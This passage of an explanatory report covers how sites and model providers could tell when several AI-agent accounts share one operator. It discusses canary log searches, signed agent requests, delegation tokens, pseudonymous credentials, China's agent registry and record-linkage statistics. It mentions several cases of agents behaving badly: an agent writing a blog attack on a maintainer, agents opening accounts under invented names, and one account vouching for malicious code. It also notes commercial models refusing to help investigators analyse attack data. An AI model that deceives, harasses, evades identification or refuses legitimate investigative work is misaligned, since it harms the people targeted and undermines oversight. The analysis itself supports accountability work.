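### When there is nothing to search

The protocol covers an agent only if a company hosts its model and logs the calls. This includes open-weight models, but not models that operators run on their own hardware. Running a model locally is already practical for demanding work. Hugging Face analyzed the attack data from the July break-in on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, because commercial models refused to process the data. Their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. OpenAI expects open-source models to soon match the capabilities of the models in that incident (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

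Chocron and colleagues think most capable agents will keep using hosted models for now, which are more convenient and usually better. That seems reasonable for difficult intrusions. But writing a rebuttal and a blog post takes much less capability, and an operator with a grievance against Ines could probably do it with a model on a home computer.

The provider must also still have the logs. Chocron and colleagues assume it keeps inputs, outputs, times and accounts for a limited period, but they don't specify how long. Some providers agree not to store certain business customers' text. Semantic searches may have to be requested sooner, because the researchers propose keeping the data the classifier uses in a short-lived cache. If Ines first suspects a campaign months later, a search for her old comments may find nothing, and new canaries will work only if the agent is still active.

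Finally, the provider has to cooperate honestly. The protocol doesn't cover providers that collude with the operator or have been compromised. In the July case, OpenAI was both the provider and the operator. Even if Hugging Face had planted a canary during the attack and sent it to OpenAI, a search limited to customers' accounts would have missed OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI would also have been searching for evidence against itself. It disclosed its role within a day of finding the connection, but a protocol can't depend on every company doing that.

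### Who may ask

Suppose Dana Holt is a real programmer with no connection to kestrel-dev, who writes under a pseudonym and uses Claude to tidy her posts. A software company she has criticised could report her as a harassing agent, send her a comment full of canaries, and wait for her to paste it into Claude. If the provider agreed to search for the canaries, it would find her account, and possibly her name and payment details.

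A government could use a canary to find readers of a banned essay. It could place a distinctive string in the essay and ask a model provider which accounts had submitted that text during a particular hour. The search would work as designed and identify people who had asked for a summary or a translation.

To prevent misuse, Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept requests only from authenticated parties with a legitimate basis, to limit and record the requests, and to review matches before acting on them. The search stays inside the provider, so the requester doesn't see unrelated sessions. These safeguards would stop a company from querying the logs directly. They offer less protection against an authenticated authority with bad reasons, since a canary contains no evidence that the person who read it did anything wrong.

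The protocol also keeps each request secret from the operator. Secrecy makes sense during an attack, because an operator who knew of the search could change accounts. But it also means that a critic like Dana Holt can't object before the provider identifies her. A provider could reduce the harm by requiring evidence of the contacts themselves before it searches, and notifying the account's owner after the investigation ends, unless a court orders otherwise.

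The provider could also reveal less by telling Ines only whether kestrel-dev and pmarsh have the same operator, without identifying the account. It would disclose the operator's name only through legal process. Even confirming a match can hurt someone who keeps two pseudonyms apart for safety, so the provider would still have to check why the requester wants to know. An identifier that agents send in advance could show whether two accounts share an operator without a search of anyone's conversations, if operators agree to use it.

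## Identity credentials for AI agents

An identifier is useful for linking only if other people can't copy it, and digital signatures provide that protection. An agent holds a private key, a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Its software signs each message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature without learning the secret. A valid signature on a request shows that it came from a holder of the private key. Whether it also reveals anything about kestrel-dev's operator depends on who that holder is.

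### Signed requests

The most developed version of this for the web is called Web Bot Auth. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, is preparing it. The current draft is by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Meunier works at Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. The method has four steps:

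1. Publish: the company that runs an agent puts its public keys at a fixed web address.
2. Sign: for each request, the agent's software signs the name of the site it is contacting and the address of its keys, and adds an expiry time.
3. Check: the site fetches the keys from that address, or uses a saved copy, and verifies the signature.
4. Decide: if the signature is valid, the site treats the address as the sender's identifier, which it can log, limit or block.

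Because the identifier is the address and not the key, the company can replace its keys without losing its history with a site.

Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. They expect the key to belong to the agent's provider, and warn against keys tied to individual people because sites could use them for tracking. If kestrel-dev and pmarsh both act through the same hosted agent, the code host will therefore see the same identifier for both of them and for all the agent's other customers. An investigator who treated that identifier as one party would make the same mistake as with Devin's shared login.

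A provider can use separate signatures for different programs that run on its service. Cloudflare's Browser Rendering service opens web pages for other programs and signs its requests. URL Scanner, one of the programs built on it, has its own signature, according to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*. A separate signature for every customer would be much more useful to Ines, but it would also allow the tracking that the draft is meant to avoid.

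The signature may also cover less than a moderator would assume. It has to cover the name of the site, but it doesn't have to cover the page or the text that the agent submits. Anyone who captured a signed request could therefore reuse its signature with a different comment on the same site until the signature expired. The draft recommends an expiry of at most 24 hours, while Cloudflare recommends about a minute, according to natielimelech-en.pages.dev's *web-bot-auth*. If the code host wants evidence that an agent sent a particular comment, it should ask for a signature that also covers a digest, a short code computed from the text.

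Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. The draft's public record, the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), shows that the working group adopted it on 1 September 2026. The group had originally planned to have specifications ready for approval by the end of April. Companies are already using earlier versions. Google signs some requests from some of its agents but advises sites to keep relying mainly on network addresses and other older checks (Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*). Akamai, which handles traffic for other companies' sites, verifies signatures for those companies and lets them allow, challenge, delay or block the sender (Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*).

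These companies mostly use signatures to decide which automated traffic to admit. A signature doesn't show that an agent behaves well, so Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced continuing checks. They test, for example, whether a bot respects a site's instructions to crawlers and slows down when asked. An agent could pass them all and still wear Ines down with polite comments.

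### Tokens that record who authorised what

The idea of giving agents identifiers is older than Web Bot Auth. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, with information attached for anyone dealing with that instance. They compared this to aviation, where an ID identifies a particular Boeing 747 and leads to information about others of the same type. After an incident, an investigator could use an AI system's ID to find out whom to contact or who could shut the system down.

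An ID alone doesn't show on whose authority an agent is acting. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing this with tokens, which are short signed statements that a site can check. One token identifies the person, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token records what the person has authorised the agent to do. The scheme builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards used for "sign in with" buttons and for apps that ask for access to a calendar.

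Suppose kestrel-dev's operator has an account with an identity provider, a company that vouches for its users to other sites. The delegation token might contain this:

- Person: user 4821
- Agent: the holder of public key K
- Permission: open pull requests and comment in Ines's library
- Expiry: noon on Friday

When kestrel-dev tries to comment, the code host checks the provider's signature, the expiry time and the permission. It also makes the agent sign something with the private key that matches K, so a thief who copied only the token couldn't use it. If pmarsh then presents a token that also names user 4821, the code host can link the two accounts without comparing writing styles or network addresses.

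Many agents use their owner's login instead of their own credentials. The OpenID Foundation's 2025 white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* argues against this because a site then can't distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. It recommends tokens that name both the agent and the person. GitHub, for example, could then distinguish a developer's own comments from those her coding agent posts under her name.

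A delegation token could also provide some evidence of what an operator intended. If the token held by matplotlib's attacker had covered only pull requests, a personal attack on a blog would have exceeded its permissions, supporting the operator's claim not to have ordered it. But permissions may be too broad for this. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID credential, point out that agents usually request and receive broad permissions, and that people may prefer an agent without limits (Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*). Permissions also describe kinds of action, so a token that lets pmarsh comment will cover a deceptive endorsement as well as an honest comment.

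In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how organisations could apply existing identity and authorisation standards to their agents. It is a consultation for a planned project and doesn't oblige a code host to do anything.

Companies seem to be moving faster on payments. Cloudflare is working with Visa and Mastercard on shopping agents built on Web Bot Auth, partly so that merchants can recognise whether an agent represents a returning customer (Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*). Akamai (2026) announced work with other companies on a "Know Your Agent" framework that ties an agent to the user it represents. Merchants have a strong reason to ask for this identification because they lose money on disputed orders, and card networks can make it a condition of payment. Ines's code host has no card network to impose such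 a condition, and a false endorsement does the host almost no harm.

### One operator's three accounts under four designs

Suppose one operator controls kestrel-dev and pmarsh on the code host and the Dana Holt account on the blog service, and both sites require a credential. The credential's design determines what each site can link.

A global identifier is the same everywhere. Verdict reports that Cloudflare planned to give each of its accounts a permanent web address as an identity, which the account's owner could extend to particular agents. If all three of the operator's accounts displayed the same address, Ines could link them herself in a minute. A stalker, or an employer looking for an employee's anonymous blog, could link accounts the same way.

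A pairwise pseudonym stays the same with one site and differs between sites. A simple way to make one is

pseudonym = F(k, site),

where k is a secret number that belongs to one person and F is a function whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know k. For the code host, F might produce 7c19 for both kestrel-dev and pmarsh. For the blog service it might produce e402. The code host sees that its two accounts match, but the two companies can't connect 7c19 to e402 even if they compare records. If the issuer of the credential keeps k, it can compute both pseudonyms and link all three accounts. More elaborate cryptography can keep k on the operator's own device and still prove to each site that the pseudonym is valid.

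An identifier per agent instance is closest to what Chan and colleagues proposed. If the operator runs a separate instance for each account, the sites see three unrelated identifiers. If a single instance runs all three accounts and shows both sites the same identifier, that identifier reveals as much as a global one. The identifier also changes when the operator restarts the agent, even if the new instance reads the old memory files and resumes the quarrel. This design is poor for establishing who is responsible over several weeks, but it is good for establishing which run of an agent did something, which would have helped with the GitHub accounts that AISI's agents passed on to each other.

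A personhood credential shows that its holder is a distinct human being without revealing which one. World ID, for example, relies on an iris scan. If a site allows only one account per person, the operator cannot open pmarsh after opening kestrel-dev. A site can also allow several accounts and use the credential to see which ones have the same person behind them. According to U.Today's *World Launches AgentKit Beta to Bring Human Identity Verification to AI Agents*, World's developer toolkit takes this second approach, letting one person delegate a World ID to several agents and platforms recognise that those agents belong to the same person.

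| Design | Who can link kestrel-dev and pmarsh | Who can link either to Dana Holt | Main weakness for Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global identifier | The code host, and everyone if it is public | The two sites together, and everyone if it is public | Exposes people who keep accounts apart for good reasons |
| Pairwise pseudonym | The code host | The issuer, if it keeps the secrets | Campaigns across sites stay hidden |
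| Identifier per agent instance | The code host, if one instance runs both accounts; otherwise the issuer, if it records who started each instance | The two sites together, if one instance runs both accounts; otherwise the issuer, if it keeps records | The operator can start a new instance |
| Personhood credential, one per person per site | Nobody needs to, because the site refuses the second account | Nobody, if the issuer can't see where people use it | The operator can borrow someone else's credential |

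The pairwise pseudonym seems the best of these for Ines. It exposes the false endorsement, which deceived her most, and nobody has to learn the operator's name. The blog post stays unlinked, but she can judge its complaint about the rejection without knowing who wrote it.

How well the design protects privacy depends partly on whether a credential's signature changes between uses. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026) describes a problem with the digital identity wallets that the European Union is introducing. European law forbids issuers to track how people use a credential, but under the current technical framework the issuer's signature is identical each time the holder shows the credential. An issuer that obtained a site's records could recognise its signature and work out who had been there. Two sites could also match their visitors by comparing signatures, even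 if the visitors used different pseudonyms, unless the wallet used a fresh copy of the credential each time.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (November 2026) introduced Trusted Agent Delegation, a proposal that combines several of these designs. Biometric Update describes four levels of identification, which a site would choose among according to risk. At the lowest level, the site can judge only the agent. The session level links the requests of one agent instance. The account level gives each user of an agent an identifier that lasts across sessions, and the unique level uses an identifier that is the same everywhere, such as a government ID or a World ID.

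Cloudflare gives the example of a personal assistant, Ezra, who runs errands for four clients. When one client has her guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. Cloudflare already offers some customers a tool that blocks a single account behind a shared agent. This would help avoid falsely linking strangers who use the same service. It does less to prevent missed links, because the account-level identifier can come from the company that runs the agent, and an operator with two subscriptions might well receive two identifiers.

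The proposal also mainly covers agents that run on a company's servers. It treats agents that run on a user's own machine, such as OpenClaw, separately (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). The agent that attacked matplotlib's maintainer apparently ran on OpenClaw, and there was no company between its operator and GitHub that could have supplied an identifier.

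### China's national identity layer

In July 2026, Yifan He and colleagues described a national identity system for agents in China. They reported that the system was built and due to launch in the third quarter of the year, and that they had no data yet from its use. They work for the system's developer and for government bodies involved in it, and He has a financial interest in the company that operates it. Outsiders can't inspect the system, so the description below relies on the paper's account.

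The system is meant to make agents traceable by the state but anonymous to every company they deal with. It does this by dividing the records between two agencies, which the paper calls split-knowledge binding. Registration works like this for an individual:

1. The person proves who they are to the Ministry of Public Security's identity service, which checks their face.
2. The service gives the State Information Center, a government institution that runs the registry of agents, a reference number for this person. The number is a pairwise pseudonym. Any other organisation would receive a different one.
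3. The person links each agent to the registry, which records the agent's public key under the reference number and issues a signed credential.
4. When the agent contacts a site that asks for identification, it uses the credential to prove that a verified person or organisation stands behind it, without revealing which.

The ministry can connect the reference number to a name but doesn't know about the agents, and the registry can connect it to the agents but doesn't know the name. To trace an agent, a legal authority has to make the registry hand over the reference number and then make the ministry identify the person.

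If Ines's code host and the blog service used this system, they could link less activity than they could with ordinary pairwise pseudonyms. Only the registry and the ministry would see the reference number, and the sites would see only an identifier for each agent. An operator with one agent for kestrel-dev and another for pmarsh would look like two unrelated verified operators. If a single agent ran all three accounts, the two sites could link them by comparing records, because an agent's identifier is the same everywhere. The sites could also link sub-agents that share their parent's key, but the signatures wouldn't show which of them had acted.

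The registry, by contrast, can link all of a person's agents across every site into one pseudonymous profile, because they share the same reference number. This reduces privacy, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Giving each agent a new number would prevent the linking, but would also make it harder to trace or cut off all of one person's agents.

The registry therefore already has the information to answer Ines's question. It could compare the reference numbers behind kestrel-dev's and pmarsh's agents and report only whether they match. The ministry wouldn't have to name anyone. The paper doesn't describe such a service. The registry may release a reference number only in response to a valid legal demand, which is also the only way for someone harmed by an agent to find out who is responsible.

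A site can ban an agent, but the person behind it can link a new one and return without the site recognising them. He and colleagues concede that this weakens bans and reputations. As a partial remedy, the registry can block everything under one reference number, again without learning the name, but only authorised government agencies may request this. He and colleagues say it isn't settled which agencies qualify or how a blocked person could appeal.

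The design also protects privacy less against the state than against companies. Both agencies belong to the same government, and no technical barrier stops an authority that can compel both from tracing someone. The person traced isn't notified, and no single body can combine the two agencies' logs to audit a complete trace. In a threshold system, a fixed number of separate parties would each have to contribute part of a cryptographic key before anyone could learn a name. He and colleagues accept that this would resist abuse better, although the state would probably appoint those parties as well. They argue that the acceptability of their own design depends on whether courts effectively constrain the tracing authority, and they don't claim that Chinese courts do.

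### Operators who refuse to enrol

Ines has most to fear from operators who don't want to be linked, and they can decline to use a credential. None of these schemes prevents this by itself. Meunier and Major write that Web Bot Auth is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them, and that nothing stops an agent from dropping one address and setting up another. Enrolment in the Chinese system is voluntary under current law. AISI's agent invented a new name for each account it opened, and an optional credential wouldn't have changed that.

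Supporters reply that a site can restrict what unidentified accounts may do. Chan and colleagues expected that the parties who deal with AI systems could create much of the incentive to adopt IDs, and He and colleagues expect the pressure to enrol to grow as more services demand proof. Large intermediaries can apply such restrictions widely. Sites that have joined Cloudflare since 15 September 2026 block agents by default on pages with advertising, according to Cloudflare's *내 사이트, 내 규칙* ("My site, my rules").

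But an agent that can pass as a person can easily evade a restriction on unidentified agents. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is not evidence that the sender is automated, human or evading anything. An agent that controls an ordinary browser from a home connection may look like any other visitor. The code host could catch it only by restricting every account without a credential, including the accounts of people who have never used an agent.

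It matters which actions the site restricts. A bug report with a failing test is useful whoever sends it, because Ines can run the test. An endorsement or a vote is useful mainly if it comes from somebody independent. The code host could let accounts without a credential report bugs and propose code, but mark their endorsements as unverified or leave their votes out of the count. pmarsh could still comment, and Ines would know not to treat the comment as a second opinion.

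In AISI's case, a strict rule against comments from unidentified accounts would have kept lbrandt-dev from vouching for the malicious code, but it wouldn't have stopped the pull request. It might also have silenced Sinan Can Demir, the student who warned that the code was malicious, if he had no credential. Marking unidentified accounts' comments instead of blocking them would have been safer, since Demir's warning included a claim that others could check.

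A credential that requires a face or iris scan probably works best against agents that open accounts on their own initiative, because they can't pass the check without a human's help. An agent that already holds its operator's credential could use it for several accounts, but a pairwise pseudonym would then link them. If AISI's agent had used a credential issued to AISI, GitHub could have seen at once that the account with the code and the account that praised the code had the same operator.

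Determined operators can recruit other people. He et al. note that real-name systems have always produced a black market in verified accounts, and they assume their own system will too. The number of recruits a campaign needs depends on the design. If each person can have only one account per site, ten sockpuppets on a site require ten recruits. Under the Chinese system, one recruit who passes the face check can link any number of agents, and a legal trace will lead to the recruit.

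A borrowed credential can also make the deception worse. If pmarsh were labeled as having a different verified human behind it, Ines would have more reason to believe the endorsement. The credential would belong to a different person, but that person would not be directing the account. Sites should therefore word such labels narrowly, for example as "uses a different credential from kestrel-dev".

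Companies that run hosted agents could take on some of the responsibility for preventing abuse. Under Trusted Agent Delegation, a site would report abusive users to the agent's company, which would have to act against them, much as email providers respond to reports of spam. Biometric Update reports that Cloudflare plans to require evidence that a company does this before giving it verified status. The scheme would not reach operators who run a model on a home computer, or those whose agents write for sites that require no credential. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the open internet as an environment with no central authority over the agents that use it. Nobody can oblige Dana Holt's blog service to ask for the same credential as the code host.

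### Newcomers and people with pseudonyms

Restrictions on unidentified accounts would mostly affect people who have done nothing wrong. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 new accounts comment in disputes on a code host in a month. Ten are sockpuppets whose operators refuse to get a credential, and the other 990 belong to honest newcomers, 40% of whom have one. Banning comments from accounts without a credential would stop all 10 sockpuppets and 594 honest people. If half of those people then got a credential, the ban would still exclude 297.

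Some people wouldn't be able to enrol. He and colleagues point out that face recognition fails more often for some groups than for others, and that anyone it rejects can't access anything that requires the credential. Other people would object to giving a company or government a scan of their face or eye in order to comment on a software library for handling dates.

*Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, a critical blog post by Agent Community, says an agent needs a minimum volume of traffic to get on Cloudflare's list of trusted bots and agents, and drops off the list if it becomes inactive. Large companies can easily meet that condition, but a hobbyist whose well-behaved agent opens three pull requests a month probably can't. A site that relied on the list would therefore treat that agent much like one that hides its identity.

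Anonymous tokens would be less of a burden on newcomers. Cloudflare, several browser makers and Shopify are developing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). A site that knows its users well could issue these tokens to prove to other sites that a human is involved. The design is supposed to prevent any site from using the tokens to track people, and the developers have given no launch date (Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*). But if the tokens can't be used to track people, they can't be used to link accounts either. The same operator could present one valid token for kestrel-dev and a second for pmarsh, and the code host would learn only that a human was behind each account.

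Pairwise pseudonyms have the opposite problem, because they link all of a person's accounts on a site, including those the person has good reason to keep separate. For example, a programmer might contribute to her employer's projects under her own name and to a censorship-evasion tool under a pseudonym. If the code host can see that both accounts belong to the same person, so can a dishonest employee, a hacker who steals the host's records, or a government with a court order.

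The host could limit this by using a narrower pseudonym. Instead of F(k, site), the operator's device would compute

pseudonym = F(k, site, project).

In Ines's library, kestrel-dev and pmarsh would then show the same value, and she could discount the endorsement. The programmer's two accounts would show different values because they are used on different projects, so even the code host couldn't match them by their pseudonyms. Such a credential would let a site enforce the rule suggested earlier, that anyone who uses more than one account in a discussion must disclose it. The site wouldn't have to rely on the operator's honesty or learn anyone's name.

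With the narrower pseudonym, an operator whom Ines bans could go on to pressure the maintainer of another project, who would see an unfamiliar value and have no way to learn about the earlier campaign. The code host couldn't ban the operator from the whole site unless it also collected a wider pseudonym and kept it sealed until there was evidence of abuse. None of the systems described above offers a pseudonym for each project, so nobody knows how many contributors would accept one or how many maintainers would ask for one.

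## Combining signals into one history of contacts

Few operators will volunteer a credential that links their accounts, so a code host usually has to combine weaker clues to tell whether kestrel-dev and pmarsh are linked. Statisticians have worked on a similar problem, called record linkage, since the 1940s. They try to decide which records refer to the same person when no reliable ID number connects them.

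*(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) traces the first computerised record linkage to 1959, when Newcombe and colleagues matched 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. Clerks had spelled names differently and left out ages, so no single item was reliable. Combining the items found about 98.3% of the true matches, and only about 0.7% of the links were wrong. Unlike the couples in these records, sockpuppet operators are usually trying to hide.

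### Weights for agreement and disagreement

In 1969, Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, gave this approach a mathematical basis. Their method needs two numbers for each signal. For accounts, m is how often the signal appears among pairs with the same operator, and u is how often it appears among all other pairs. The weight of a match is

weight = log₂(m / u).

A weight of 1 doubles the odds that the accounts share an operator, and a weight of −1 halves them. If the signal is absent, the weight is log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u)), which is negative for any useful signal. If nobody can observe the signal, the weight is zero.

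The numbers below are invented for illustration. A disclosure marker or a program such as AgenTag might identify the tool, and a check like Wikipedia's CheckUser might provide the network record.

| Signal | m | u | Weight if present | Weight if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same AI tool | 0.9 | 0.4 | +1.2 | −2.6 |
| Similar active hours | 0.5 | 0.05 | +3.3 | −0.9 |
| One endorses the other's pull request within an hour | 0.3 | 0.002 | +7.2 | −0.5 |
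| Shared network origin | 0.4 | 0.001 | +8.6 | −0.7 |

The calculation also needs a starting point, the prior, which is the share λ of all pairs that have the same operator. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to free record-linkage software, turns the prior into a weight as well, adds everything up, and converts the total M back into a probability:

M = log₂(λ / (1 − λ)) + sum of the signals' weights

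probability = 2ᴹ / (1 + 2ᴹ).

Suppose one pair of accounts in 10,000 shares an operator, which gives the prior a weight of −13.3. If kestrel-dev and pmarsh use the same tool and keep similar hours, and pmarsh endorses kestrel-dev's pull request within an hour, these three signals add 11.7. The total is −1.6, or a probability of about 25% that the accounts share an operator. If the code host then finds that both accounts connect from the same network origin, the total rises to about 7 and the probability to about 99%.

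The prior is so low that the first three signals raise the probability that the accounts are related to only 25%, although most people would find them damning. In this example, only a match on the code host's private record overcomes that prior. A mismatch would lower the probability only from 25% to 17%, because most operators with two accounts in this example don't use the same connection for both.

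In Fellegi and Sunter's method, an investigator first chooses tolerable rates of false links and missed links, which determine two thresholds. Pairs above the higher threshold become links, pairs below the lower one become non-links, and a person checks the possible links in between. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same error rates leaves fewer pairs to check by hand. The proof assumes that m and u are known.

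### Where m and u come from

For some signals, an investigator can estimate both numbers by counting. Fellegi and Sunter show that two records that share a rare surname deserve a higher weight than two that share a common one. The same reasoning applies to AI tools. Suppose a share f of accounts uses a certain tool, and an operator with two accounts uses the same tool on both 90% of the time. Two unrelated accounts both use the tool with probability f², and two accounts with one operator do so with probability 0.9f. The ratio m/u is therefore 0.9/f, which is 1.5 for a tool with a 60% share and 45 for a tool with a 2% share. The single figure of 0.9/0.4 in the table averages over these differences.

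Other signals need examples in which somebody already knows who controls each account. The 0.3 for endorsements has a rough precedent in Kumar and colleagues' finding that one account supported the other in about 30% of human sockpuppet pairs in news comment sections. But that figure covers support at any time, so the share of pairs in which one account endorses the other's pull request within an hour is probably lower. If m were 0.1, the 25% in the example would fall to 10%. If m stayed at 0.3 but quick endorsements between strangers were ten times as common as assumed, the 25% would fall to about 3%.

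The right value also depends on the kind of link the investigator is looking for. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) reserves the term "sockpuppets" for accounts that one person runs at the same time, and treats accounts opened after a ban as a separate problem. Endorsements are useful evidence only for accounts that are active at the same time. If Ines bans kestrel-dev and a new account arrives a week later with the same patch, kestrel-dev can't endorse the new account, so the lack of an endorsement shouldn't count against the link.

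Statistical agencies often check their links by hand. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024) describes how Statistics Canada has people review pairs of records, typically after sorting the pairs into bands by weight. A code host could do the same and learn, for example, that half the pairs with a calculated probability of 90% are wrong. But a reviewer comparing two accounts may have no way to find out who operates them. Confirmed cases such as AISI's would make better test data, but they come from operators who kept records and published them, and other operators may behave differently.

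### When several signals have one cause

Adding the weights is valid only if the signals are independent both among pairs of accounts that share an operator and among pairs that don't. For instance, among pairs with different operators, a shared network origin must be no more common when the accounts are active at similar hours than when they aren't. According to *A hierarchical Bayesian approach to record linkage and population size problems* (2010), this assumption often fails in practice because one cause can produce several disagreements, and the estimates of m and u then lose their meaning.

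With agents, one cause can easily produce several agreements. Two strangers who subscribe to the same hosted agent may match on all four signals in the table. The calculation counts these matches as four separate coincidences, although they all result from both people buying the same product.

In the example, shared network origins occur in 0.1% of all unrelated pairs. Suppose they occur in 10% of the unrelated pairs that already match on the other three signals, because many of those pairs use the same service. The network record then multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.1 = 4 instead of 0.4/0.001 = 400, and the probability is about 57% instead of 99%.

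Dependence between signals can also hide a link. An operator careful enough to use a different tool for each persona will probably also use separate connections and different hours. An investigator who adds up those three mismatches counts one decision three times as evidence against a link.

Binette and Steorts describe models that allow for such interactions. In a comparison they cite, these models helped when the signals were poor at separating matches from non-matches, but made little difference when the signals were good. Most public signals about agents are poor. A simpler precaution is to group signals that probably share a cause and count only the strongest in each group. This loses some information but prevents the worst inflation.

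Binette and Steorts also report that these methods often don't achieve the error rates claimed for them in practice. For the check on the 1990 US census, staff set the thresholds by "eyeballing" lists of candidate pairs. So a probability of 99% from this calculation is a reason to look at the accounts, but unless somebody has checked a sample, it doesn't mean that 99 of 100 such pairs share an operator.

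### Half a million pairs

Suppose the code host compares every account with every other among 1,000 accounts that comment on bug reports. That makes 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and at one in 10,000, about 50 of them have the same operator. Suppose also that the host's program finds all 50 and wrongly links only 0.1% of the others. It then adds about 500 false links, and the share of its links that are right is

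50 / (50 + 500) ≈ 9%.

A better detection rate can't help here, because the program already finds every true pair. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about programs that look for intrusions on computer networks. When intrusions are rare, the rate of false alarms limits how useful a detector can be.

For 90% of its links to be right, the program could make only five or six false ones, or about one for every 90,000 unrelated pairs. It would be hard to show that any program is that accurate. Even if it made no mistakes on 270,000 pairs known to be unrelated, that result would barely support a claim of this accuracy at the usual 95% confidence level. The pairs also overlap, since each account appears in 999 of them, so one unusual account could produce many false links at once.

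Record linkage has a partial solution called blocking, which compares only records that already have something in common. If the host compares only the 20 accounts that took part in Ines's dispute, there are 190 pairs, and a false-link rate of 0.1% would produce a false link in about one in five disputes of that size.

But the 0.1% rate may not hold inside a dispute, where people share interests and react to the same events. Suppose that in a heated thread, 5% of unrelated pairs endorse each other within an hour. If m is unchanged, the weight for an endorsement falls from 7.2 to 2.6. An investigator who raises the prior because pmarsh turned up to support kestrel-dev, and then adds the full 7.2 for that support, has counted the same fact twice.

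Blocking also misses any true match among the pairs it skips. Dana Holt never commented on the code host, so the host's program would treat her as unrelated without making a comparison.

### How one bad link joins strangers

Linked pairs of accounts still have to be combined into groups before anybody can read a history of contacts. The simplest method, which Pacheco and colleagues used, groups accounts that are linked directly or through other accounts. This seems logical, since if kestrel-dev and pmarsh have the same operator, and so do pmarsh and rvasquez, then all three have the same operator.

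The logic holds only if every link is right and every account has a single operator. If two people share the pmarsh login, kestrel-dev and rvasquez can belong to different people even though both links are correct. A chain also becomes less certain with each added link. If five links are each 90% certain and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is only 59%.

A single false link between two correct groups of ten accounts creates 100 false pairs, because every account in one group becomes linked to every account in the other. In the previous example, if the 550 or so links fell at random among the 1,000 accounts, the largest group would typically contain on the order of a hundred people, nearly all of them strangers to each other.

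On YouTube, a penalty can follow such a chain from one channel to another. According to YouTube's *Channel or account terminations*, a termination covers all of a person's existing channels, any they open later, and any in which they repeatedly or prominently appear. SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned* describes Enderman, who said in November 2025 that YouTube had banned his second channel because of a link to another channel with three copyright strikes. He had no apparent connection to that channel. YouTube also banned his main channel, but later reinstated it. If his account is right, the link to the other channel was false, and the penalty then spread to his main channel through the correct link between his own two channels.

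Correlation clustering is less vulnerable to such chains because it also counts the pairs that don't match. Binette and Steorts describe it as choosing the groups that maximise the number of links inside groups plus the number of non-links between groups. Suppose the program links kestrel-dev to pmarsh, pmarsh to rvasquez, and rvasquez to a fourth account, tolsen, but finds no link for the other three pairs. Putting all four in one group scores 3, for the three links inside it. Grouping kestrel-dev with pmarsh and rvasquez with tolsen scores 5, for two links inside groups and three non-links between them, so the method splits the chain between pmarsh and rvasquez.

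This is right if the middle link is accidental, such as a shared cloud gateway, but wrong if one operator runs all four accounts and has kept most of them well separated. Finding the best grouping also becomes impractical for large numbers of accounts, so programs use approximations. Whatever the method, a moderator should be able to see which pairs in a group have direct evidence and which are linked only through a third account.

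### Scoring the sequence

Once the accounts are grouped, a detector can evaluate their contacts together. Suppose it scores each contact for how much pressure it puts on Ines, and alerts a moderator when one party's total exceeds 5. kestrel-dev's long rebuttal scores 3, pmarsh's endorsement scores 2 and the Dana Holt post scores 3. No account triggers an alert on its own, but if one operator runs all three, the total is 8 and the detector alerts the moderator to a campaign.

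If Dana Holt is a stranger, the correct totals are 5 and 3, and there should be no alert. Her post is the only step that takes the quarrel outside the project, so falsely linking her to the other two makes an argument about code look as if it escalated into a public attack on the person who maintains it.

A missed link has the opposite effect. If one operator wrote all three texts but the detector leaves out the blog, the history ends with a friendly comment from pmarsh, and the quarrel seems to have died down.

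It might seem safer to multiply each score by the probability of the link. Suppose the moderator is 99% sure that pmarsh belongs with kestrel-dev and 25% sure that Dana Holt does. The weighted total is

3 + 0.99 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 ≈ 5.7,

which is enough for an alert. But the true total can exceed 5 only if Dana Holt is part of the group, and the probability of that is 25%. The near-certain link to pmarsh pushes the average over the limit without making the alert any more likely to be right. It would be better to report the chance that the true total exceeds 5, and to name the link on which that chance depends.

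Another weakness of adding scores is that totals grow with time. Somebody who disagrees politely with Ines twice a year will eventually pass any fixed limit. The detector needs a time window, or scores that fade, and the right length depends on how patient the operator is. A one-week window would have missed the accounts that pressed Lasse Collin to share control of XZ Utils.

### Detectors that pool evidence

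Researchers have begun building detectors that judge activity across several sessions or accounts, mainly to catch people who split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests to an AI model. Three papers from 2026 test different ways of combining the evidence.

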